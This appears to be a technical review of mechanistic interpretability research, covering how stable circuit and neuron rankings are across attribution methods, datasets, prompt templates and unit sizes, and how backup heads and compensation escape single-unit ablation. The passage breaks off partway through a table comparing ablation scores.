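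Researchers already knew that scoring methods can disagree. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of finding neurons associated with a linguistic concept, such as a part of speech. Two compare activations directly and four train a classifier on them, so none measures the effect of an intervention. Only the pairs of methods that agreed most reached the overlap of more than 60% among top neurons mentioned in the paper's summary. In BERT, one pair shared up to 66% of its top neurons and another up to 64%. One of the classifiers shared at most 29% with any other method, although random selections shared less than 3%. Fan and colleagues treat agreement between methods as a sign of correctness, but acknowledge that a group of similar methods could therefore be rated above a better one that disagrees with them.

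Results within the EAP family sometimes differ even more. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of formula, averaging rule and replacement value on the same data, and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical of the seven. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on greater-than, one setting's circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the typical circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only three. On IOI, one pair shared a single connection out of 14. These circuits matched the full model's answers about equally often, though on IOI that was only about 30% of the time.

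Two methods can also agree completely on the strongest connections and still have a very low index. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, one method selected 448 connections and had an index of 0.016 with a typical circuit of seven. This is the highest possible index for circuits of these sizes, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven connections. The low overlap reflects how many connections each method selected, as it does for some of Mahale's circuits.

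Méloux and colleagues also varied several choices at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections (about 1.4%) appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Four appeared in more than 80%, and the most frequent was the connection from MLP block 10 to the output.

In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the contrasting input by adding random noise to the token vectors, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and the overlap between them varied most around 0.2. In a linear network, stronger noise would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The circuits might have changed because the real network responds differently to small and large disturbances, or because the gradient formulas become less accurate as the disturbance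 grows. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Méloux and colleagues regard each strength as a different experimental question and recommend that researchers report results for a range of strengths.

### Separating estimation error from real variation

A simple model helps to show which of these problems researchers can fix. Suppose that a formula's score on example $i$ equals the exact effect plus a constant error $b$ and a varying error that averages zero. Let $\sigma_S^2$ be the variance of the exact effects and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ that of the varying error. If the two are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of an average over $N$ independent examples is

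$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}$$

A better formula reduces $b$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. It can't reduce $\sigma_S^2$, which reflects real differences in how the network handles different examples. More examples reduce the whole second term but leave $b$ unchanged. Bootstrapping can't detect $b$. In the two-unit table above, EAP would rank A first on each of a thousand copies of the example, so the wrong ranking would look perfectly stable.

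Wu and colleagues tested whether conductance removes some of the instability. For each task they drew four datasets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit in each and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this for two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, separately for each sentence template. Across tasks and circuit sizes, conductance gave a Jaccard index at least as high as EAP-IG's, and often higher. Both methods used the same data and 200 steps, so the improvement must come from the formula. At least part of EAP-IG's instability is therefore estimation error that researchers can avoid without using more data or steps.

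The more stable circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better. In GPT-2 XL, circuits chosen by conductance did better on almost all templates for subject-verb agreement, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues explain that running a circuit means patching everything outside it, which moves the activations off the path along which the formula computed its scores. These errors may be large enough to hide the benefit of a better formula.

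### How many examples a ranking needs

*RACE* provides some of the most detailed data on the effect of sample size. It scores each neuron in Qwen3-4B by how consistently its output points in the same direction as the combined output of its layer's MLP block or attention heads. The score is an average over examples, as ablation effects are, although it is not itself an ablation effect. The table adds detail to the earlier comparison between subsets of the paper's 378 programming problems and the full set, for the top 1% of neurons in each layer.

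| Problems in subset | Jaccard index, MLP neurons | Jaccard index, attention neurons | Equivalent size of two separate sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 21 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 115 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 270 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 850 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2,900 |

The last column corrects for the fact that each subset is part of the full set, which pushes the index towards 1 as the subset grows. For a score with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the average over $n$ problems and the average over all 378 has variance $\sigma^2(1/n - 1/378)$. For two separate sets of $m$ problems, the variance is $2\sigma^2/m$. Setting these equal gives

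$$m = \frac{2}{1/n - 1/378}$$

So the index of 0.82 for MLP neurons is roughly what two analysts would get if each used a different set of 270 problems, and they would need about 2,900 each to reach 0.92. These figures are approximate because *RACE* also lowers a neuron's score when the evidence is uncertain. The table comes from a single random choice of subsets and one model, so the numbers may not hold for other networks or scores. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in vision transformers, which process images, also became steadily more stable with more data.

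When more data isn't available, researchers can resample the data they have and keep only the units whose scores stay consistent. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) scores each connection on $\tau$ bootstrap datasets and calculates the interval $\mu_e \pm z\,\sigma_e/\sqrt{\tau}$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $\tau$ scores. It keeps the connection if the whole interval lies on one side of a threshold. But $\sigma_e$ already estimates the sampling error, so dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ narrows the interval as researchers add bootstrap datasets, even though these add no new information. A connection with an uncertain score can therefore still pass.

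*Certified Circuits* repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset, searches for the circuit again each time, and counts how often each component appears. If a component is neither included nor excluded often enough, the method leaves it unclassified. The stability guarantee covers only the classified components, and the resulting circuits are smaller.

*CIRCUS* (2026) looks for connections that recur across 25 combinations of settings. Only 2.5% of the connections appeared under all 25, and 73% appeared under fewer than half. The Spearman correlation between how often a connection appeared and how much ablating it changed the behaviour was 0.29, so recurrence alone is a weak guide to a connection's importance.

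## Changing the wording, the task or the size of the unit

If a network handles different wordings of a task with different units, the units' average importance may not describe what the network does on any of the wordings, even with enough examples to estimate that average precisely.

### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu and colleagues built 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts from different sentence templates, scored every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately, and found a circuit for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. They found the same two groups when they compared complete rankings of connections instead of circuits. The network also used different circuits for different templates on IOI.

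The agreement templates suggest a possible reason. In "The books from the shelves", the verb has to agree with "books", so the model must carry that noun's number past "shelves". In "The books that the author", the verb agrees with the last word, "author", whose number is already available at the position where the model predicts the verb. The model probably relies less on attention heads for the second kind of prompt.

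Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also give an example in which they patched a circuit taken from one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but this made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt. However, the paper's 30 agreement templates formed only two groups, so a handful of circuits might cover most phrasings. The harder problem is that researchers have no principled way to tell which group a new template belongs to.

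Wu and colleagues regard the separate circuits as redundant because a person would solve every version of such a task with one procedure. They checked whether sparse training, which forces most of a network's weights to be zero, makes the circuits merge. On a task where the model closes a quotation in Python code, circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may simply have used the same units for more purposes.

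### What an average over variants describes

Suppose half of the prompts follow template 1 and half follow template 2, and six connections have these scores:

| Connections | Template 1 | Template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, $a_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $b_1$, $b_2$ | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| $c_1$, $c_2$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A circuit of two connections would consist of $a_1$ and $a_2$ for template 1, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for template 2. Ranking by average score gives $c_1$ and $c_2$, which are in neither circuit. A circuit of six connections contains all of these, so it looks like one mechanism although each template uses only part of it. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If 90% of them followed template 1, the average score of $b_1$ and $b_2$ would fall to 0.1, and a small circuit would leave out connections that the network needs for template 2.

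Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced such a combined circuit by mixing addition problems with entity binding, a task in which the model reads which object is in which box and names the object in a given box. Each circuit contained the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but -0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.60 on its own task but 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixed data had 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

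The team then tested variants of one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. To test whether the circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, they computed

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is a set of test prompts from variant $j$. The transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than sampling noise could explain. The table counts the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

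| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so the overall rate mostly reflects that task. The rate was lower for IOI (3 of 21 pairs), but every pair transferred both ways for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated sequence. How well one ranking covers a task therefore depends heavily on the task.

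One-way transfer is the most common result and the hardest to interpret. One variant may need everything the other needs and more, or the two mechanisms may only partly overlap. *Induction Meets Biology* found an apparent example of the first case in ESM-3, a protein sequence model that fills in hidden amino acids. The circuit for mutated repeats (segments that recur with mutations) also worked fully on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats did not fully work on mutated ones. The circuit for mutated repeats was also larger, containing about 17% of the components rather than 14%.

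Overlap between circuits predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Circuits that failed both ways still typically shared about 62% of their connections, far more than the 5% expected by chance. An auditor therefore can't assume that a circuit from one variant will explain another just because their rankings share most of their top connections.

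Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before averaging. Their method computes attribution scores for the connections on each example, clusters examples with similar scores, and then finds a circuit for each cluster. It separated different tasks perfectly, and it separated most examples in the seven pairs of variants that failed to transfer in either direction. But for the other 129 pairs, its clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. Any errors in the attribution scores also carry over to the groups.

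### Why paraphrasing changed circuits less

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues as finding that paraphrased prompts can yield very different circuits. The average Jaccard index of 0.80 reported above suggests a smaller effect, and this discrepancy needs explaining if wording matters as much as Wu and colleagues found.

Averaging could explain much of this, because Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets. In the six-connection example, any two datasets with an even mix of the templates give the same average scores, and therefore the same circuit, even though the templates share few important connections. Paraphrases may also keep a sentence's grammar intact and stay within one group of templates. The average leaves out subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found two almost separate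 groups.

A ranking can therefore be very stable across datasets and still apply to only one kind of sentence. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. All their prompts followed one template, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should end with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should end with a thing. Circuits found with three sampling seeds had Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0. But the circuits transferred unevenly to related tests of the same distinction, and Punzo and colleagues warn against treating them as universal animacy circuits.

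### Consistency and specificity

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Li and Subramani, is the fullest test of whether a ranking describes a task. They measured both consistency across examples and specificity. A circuit is specific if its units matter more to its own task than to others. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

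For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the top 10% of units by attribution score. Let $C_i$ be the set for example $i$, and let $S$ be the task circuit, which contains every unit that appears in at least half of these sets. They measured consistency as

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

They then zero-ablated $S$ and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of units does some damage, so they compared the result with a control set $R$, drawn at random from the units outside $S$ and meant to have the same number of units of each type:

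$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R\ \text{removed}) - \text{acc}(S\ \text{removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 100% to 80% without the control set and to 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.6.

To measure specificity, they also removed the other tasks' circuits. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing each of the other five. The table gives results for two kinds of unit and two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Reuse is a median, and the other columns are means.

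| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap in points, zero ablation | Gap in points, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit typically did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of an average example's set. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

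A reuse of 4% is well above chance. If each example's top 10% were random, a neuron would appear in about 10% of the sets and almost never in half of them, so reuse would be practically zero. For most tasks, removing the small core of recurring neurons does far more damage than removing random neurons, but for IOI it left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific parts within the component circuits. They split each pair of task circuits into shared components and those used by only one task, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's set. For most tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task that used them. Addition was the exception. When its exclusive components were removed, it lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

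In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads) belonged to all six task circuits. Head 4:10 gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, and such heads seem to do little with the content. Head 15:18 gave 74% to the body of the prompt and often picked out the relevant words, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. Such a head may matter to many tasks because it does something they all need. Li and Subramani suggest that such sharing could help a model to generalise, in which case low specificity would be a property of the model rather than a fault in the method.

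### A circuit that contains nearly every block

High component reuse in Gemma-2-2B shows little more than that MLP blocks outscore attention heads. The model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% holds about 24 components. For addition, EAP-IG fills nearly all of these places with MLP blocks. If each example's set were a random choice of 24 of the 26 blocks, each block would appear in 92% of the sets. All 26 would then count as recurring, and reuse would be 100%.

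The same counting affects specificity. Removing 24 of a model's 26 MLP blocks will ruin performance on almost any task, not just the one used to choose them. A circuit this large also makes an exactly matched control set impossible, because only two MLP blocks remain outside it. The control must be smaller or contain more heads, so it probably does less damage, which would inflate the necessity scores. Llama-3.2-3B has the same problem on addition, where the circuit includes all 28 of its MLP blocks.

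The RelP circuits contain more attention heads, so they avoid much of this problem. Their reuse of 78.4% is better evidence that important components recur across examples. But a necessity of 0.11 means that removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random components of the same types. So the evidence that components recur in these models is stronger than the evidence that those components matter more than others of their type.

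### EAP-IG and relevance patching

RelP multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, as EAP does, but computes the gradient through a modified copy of the network. The copy produces the same outputs but treats some quantities, including the attention weights, as constants. It also replaces each activation function $\sigma(u)$ with $u$ times the ratio $\sigma(u)/u$, held constant, so the gradient uses the average slope between zero and $u$ instead of the slope at $u$.

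This can correct the saturation error described above, where behaviour stops rising once an activation reaches 1. At an activation of 3, the slope is 0 but the ratio is 1/3, and multiplying that ratio by the change of 3 gives the correct score of 1. However, Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the contrasting input, where the activation is 0. The ratio there is 1 (by convention, the slope at zero), so the score is 3. EAP-IG would give 1, as shown above. Some of the disagreement between the methods may therefore come from where each one takes its gradient.

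The two methods' component scores disagreed widely, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.36. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.61 in the Llama models and between 0.13 and 0.42 in the Gemma models. Changing the method also altered the list of important components more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons, while EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

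The contrast between consistent components and specific neurons held under both methods. But a particular head or block that is important for a task under one method might well not be under the other.

### Reuse during training

Li and Subramani also used EAP-IG to measure reuse at ten checkpoints in the training of OLMo-2-1B. Under a stricter rule, they counted a component as recurring only if it appeared in at least 95% of the examples' sets. Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training run of about 4 trillion tokens, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and 0% to 19% on the other tasks.

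For most of that run, the model did little better than guessing on addition, the science questions and the colour questions. Its component rankings were therefore most consistent when it could not yet do these tasks. The recurring components may have been doing something general, such as recognising the prompt format. Later, the model may have learned to treat different examples differently, which would lower the reuse of components as performance improved.

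After a final stage of training on selected data, reuse on the colour questions rose to between 30% and 33% as accuracy rose from 38% to 98%, but reuse on IOI fell to 7%. Low baseline accuracy also makes necessity hard to interpret, since an ablation can't make a model much worse if it already performs near chance. This may explain some of the low scores on Boolean logic, where Gemma-2-2B got only 51% of the true-or-false test questions right.

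### Why larger units look steadier

*Induction Meets Biology* shows a similar difference between components and neurons when rankings come from averages instead of single examples. The team sampled 500 protein sequences with each of five seeds and counted the units that appeared in at least four of the five resulting circuits. The table gives this count as a share of the units that appeared in any circuit.

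| Unit | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 149 of 180 (83%) | 102 of 124 (82%) |
| MLP blocks | 45 of 47 (96%) | 32 of 35 (91%) |
| Neurons | 3,394 of 9,461 (36%) | 3,510 of 19,233 (18%) |

These percentages make neurons look less stable than they are, because every neuron selected under even one seed counts toward the total. The number of recurring neurons is roughly 60% of the number in an average circuit in ESM-3 and a little over 40% in ESM-C. Both figures are much higher than the 4% reuse in the language models, probably because averaging over 500 sequences removes much of the variation between single examples. The team suggests that neurons remain noisier than heads because the method keeps a fixed percentage of neurons in each layer, whether or not their scores stand out, and because some neurons may matter only for particular proteins.

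The Jaccard index expected by chance depends on the share of units selected, not on their total number, so having fewer units does not by itself raise agreement. A small total can raise agreement when it leaves few other units to select, as with Gemma's 26 MLP blocks. The same happens in the two protein models, whose circuits include most of their MLP blocks.

Larger units also have more functions. Li and Subramani point to superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Two tasks can then rely on different features inside the same block, and the block will rank high for both. A stable ranking of blocks could therefore hide differences in what the network computes inside them.

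Pooling is a third reason. A block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' activations, so its EAP or EAP-IG score is the sum of its neurons' scores, apart from any rescaling of the output. Suppose a block has $n$ neurons whose scores all have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across examples, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The coefficient of variation of the block's score is

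$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)r}$$

Each block in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron's score is ten times its mean $\mu$, and the neurons vary independently, the coefficient of variation of the block's total score is 0.10. A correlation of 0.01 between neurons raises it to 1.0. Pooling can therefore make a block look steady even if almost all of its neurons are erratic, but it helps less when the neurons vary together.

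If a researcher treated the whole network as one unit, it would rank first on every example and task, so the ranking would be perfectly consistent but would not show which parts matter for which task. Researchers could measure the effect of pooling by putting random neurons into groups as large as the real blocks and ranking those groups. If the same random groups ranked highly as consistently as the real blocks do, the blocks' consistency would be little evidence of how the network is organised.

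### Features from sparse autoencoders

A third kind of unit, the sparse autoencoder feature, might combine the advantages of components and neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature stands for one concept, even if the model spreads that concept over many neurons.

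Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on Gemma-2-2B with published autoencoders, which supply 16,384 features for each of 26 layers. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, so the team added back the error $e$:

$$x = \text{decode}(f) + e$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after a layer and $f$ contains the features' activations. Ablating a feature sets its entry in $f$ to zero and leaves $e$ unchanged, so it misses any part of the computation that takes place in $e$. On these tasks, the error $e$ contained between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer.

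The features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features had the advantage of smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not improve reuse on the three tasks where the team tried them.

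IOI is the clearest example of a task where a single list of recurring features leaves out the ones the model needs to answer. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides the probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

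Rankings of features can also vary with the autoencoder's own training seed. Li and Subramani cite work by Song and colleagues on the inconsistency of the features that autoencoders find, and warn that this inconsistency may distort feature circuits. If a retrained autoencoder finds different features, the ranking changes even if the language model stays the same. Before comparing two such rankings, researchers would have to match the features, just as they have to match neurons between training runs. The Gemma experiments compare total reuse and necessity for autoencoders of two sizes, so they can't show whether both autoencoders found the same features.

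## Redundancy, backup units and the limits of removing one unit at a time

An ordinary importance score measures the effect of removing one unit while leaving the others intact. A unit that helps produce a behaviour can therefore score zero if another unit can produce the same effect. Suppose the output is $y=\max(a,b)$ and both units have an activation of 1. Zero-ablating either one leaves $y$ at 1, so both score 0, yet ablating both lowers $y$ to 0. A third unit that adds only 0.1 to the output would rank above them.

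The opposite error occurs when the output requires both units, as in $y=ab$. Ablating either one lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so each scores 1, and the two scores add up to twice the drop from ablating both.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result, always add up to the joint effect. Let $v(T)$ be the output when only the units in the set $T$ work. The Shapley value of unit $i$ among $n$ units is

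$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ \text{without}\ i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) gives this formula for the input features of a prediction model, but the formula works for any set of contributors. It averages the change in output when unit $i$ is switched on, over every possible order of switching on the units. With $\max(a,b)$, the first unit raises the output by 1 and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. With $ab$, only the second unit raises the output, and each again gets 0.5.

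| Output | Ablation score of each unit | Damage from ablating both | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so an engineer can't use them to determine whether it is safe to remove one of the units.

### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If both rocks hit at the same moment, the result is overdetermined, meaning that several causes act together and each would be enough alone. If Suzy's rock hits first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. In a network, preemption means that one unit's activity stops another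 from having an effect, and the second takes over when the first is removed.

Mueller argues that preemption is easier to uncover than overdetermination. With preemption, a researcher who has found the first unit can ablate it and search again for units that now matter. With overdetermination, nothing indicates where to start, so the researcher may have to test sets of units, and GPT-2 small's neurons alone form about 680 million pairs.

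Even with preemption, though, an ordinary search finds the first unit only if the backup compensates incompletely, or if the researcher measures the first unit's contribution directly instead of the change in output after its removal. If Billy's rock always breaks the bottle when Suzy's throw is stopped, stopping her throw changes nothing, and it looks unimportant too.

By 2024, researchers had found examples of preemption in language models, but Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several units push towards the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Mueller still warns against treating a few missed units as harmless, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and removing one unit at a time would then miss those kinds more often.

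### How researchers found the IOI backups

Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, which inserts a head's activation from a contrasting sentence only along routes that reach the output without passing through another attention head. This keeps other heads from responding to the change, so the method measures only the head's direct effect. Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so the team mean-ablated all three name movers together to check for others. This caused the 5% drop described earlier. They then repeated path patching with the three heads still ablated and labelled the eight heads with the largest direct effects "backup name movers".

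In the intact network, four of these eight heads closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the repeated name from its first mention, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

MLP blocks showed a similar pattern. GPT-2 small still performed well on the task without any single block after the first, but it failed when all of these blocks were removed together. A ranking based on single removals would have placed each of them low.

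The backups led Wang and colleagues to add a test called completeness. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and either one can produce the answer. The first circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. To expose the omission, a researcher removes the same units $K$ from the proposed circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$, and compares the remaining performance $F$:

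$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

If $K$ is the whole first circuit, nothing remains of $C$, but the full model still works through the second circuit. A complete circuit needs a low value for every possible $K$. There are too many to check, so the team tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up $K$ one unit at a time. The first two methods gave low values, but the greedy search found sets with values up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact model's logit difference, so even this carefully studied circuit is incomplete.

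### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, DeepMind researchers measured compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with 32 layers. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. At the last token of each prompt, they resample-ablated either all the attention heads in one layer together or one MLP block, using replacement values from 15 other prompts.

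The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer without passing through later layers. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated, including the effect of later layers' responses. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

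Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was ablated. The changes in the direct effects of all later layers then added up to about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 was ablated, its direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. Typically, one later attention layer increased its contribution, while late MLP blocks that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less.

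Compensation of this size can reorder a ranking. If a layer adds $D$ directly and later layers restore a share $r$ of it after it is removed, the ablation score is $D(1-r)$. A layer that adds 1.0 and has 70% of it restored scores 0.3, below a layer that adds 0.4 and has no backup. The study ablated whole layers on factual prompts, so it doesn't show which heads compensate or how common the effect is in other kinds of text.

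### Scoring units after others have gone

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, a paper from July 2026, proposes a score for finding backups. The researcher first supplies a set $P$ of units already known to matter, such as the three name movers. The method then ablates every other unit $u$ twice, once with $P$ working and once with $P$ removed. If $z_0$ is the intact model's vector of logits and $z_M$ the vector after ablating the set $M$, the two effects are

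$$\delta_u=z_0-z_{\{u\}},\qquad \delta_{u|P}=z_P-z_{P\cup\{u\}}$$

and the score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{score}_P(u)=E(\delta_{u|P})-E(\delta_u)$$

The size $E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. An equal change to every logit correctly counts as zero, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A unit that matters just as much after $P$ is removed as before also scores zero, however important it is.

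The second ablation is necessary because a dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit in the intact model. The paper proves this with an example that, reduced to a single output, is

$$y=q+(1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is 1 while the primary units work and 0 after they are removed, and the backup $b$ has an activation of 1. Another unit, $n$, also has an activation of 1 but never affects the output. While $q=1$, the output is 1 regardless of $b$, so ablating either $b$ or $n$ has no effect and both gradients are zero. Any score based only on a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model is therefore the same for both units. Once $q=0$, the output equals $b$, so ablating $b$ lowers it to 0, while ablating $n$ still has no effect.

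When $q$ and $b$ can only be 0 or 1, this function is identical to $\max(q,b)$, so a researcher can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination by measuring the output alone. They also have to check whether the second unit's own contribution changes when the first is removed.

A second proof relates the change in a unit's effect to interactions. For two units $u$ and $s$, the interaction is the extra damage from ablating both together:

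$$I_{\{u,s\}}=\delta_{\{u,s\}}-\delta_u-\delta_s$$

A larger set's interaction is whatever remains of its joint effect after subtracting the effects and interactions of all its smaller subsets. The change in $u$'s effect is then exactly the sum of its interactions with every non-empty subset $R$ of the removed units:

$$\delta_{u|P}-\delta_u=\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq P} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

With three name movers, the sum for each candidate has seven terms: three for the candidate with one name mover, three for the candidate with two, and one for the candidate with all three. The method measures only the total of these terms. Positive and negative terms can cancel, and the total can't be used to tell which name mover a backup covers for.

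### Testing the score on known backups

The main test used GPT-2 small because its IOI circuit is the only one with documented backup heads. Zero-ablating the three name movers lowered the model's logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29. The intact model's 2.57 is below the 3.56 reported by Wang and colleagues, probably because this test used a single sentence template. The next table compares the drops from ablating heads separately and together.

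| Ablated heads | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

As in the $\max(a,b)$ example, each group looks nearly dispensable while the other works. But the documented backups account for only part of the compensation. After the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 disappeared, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from -0.77 to 0.39, partly because some heads that normally oppose the correct name probably stopped doing so.

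The researchers used AUC to measure how well each ranking separated the eight backups from the other 133 heads. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, single ablation 0.603, and the best attribution method applied to the intact model 0.665. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, lower than conditional co-ablation because some heads matter both with and without the name movers.

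With an AUC of 0.941, about eight other heads still outrank the typical backup. The top eight contained only four backups, and the top 20 contained about six. The ranking was fairly stable across four sampling seeds, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.91 and an average Jaccard index of 0.85 for the top eight.

The advantage over single ablation held under all four replacement values:

| Replacement value | Single ablation, AUC | Conditional co-ablation, AUC |
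|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
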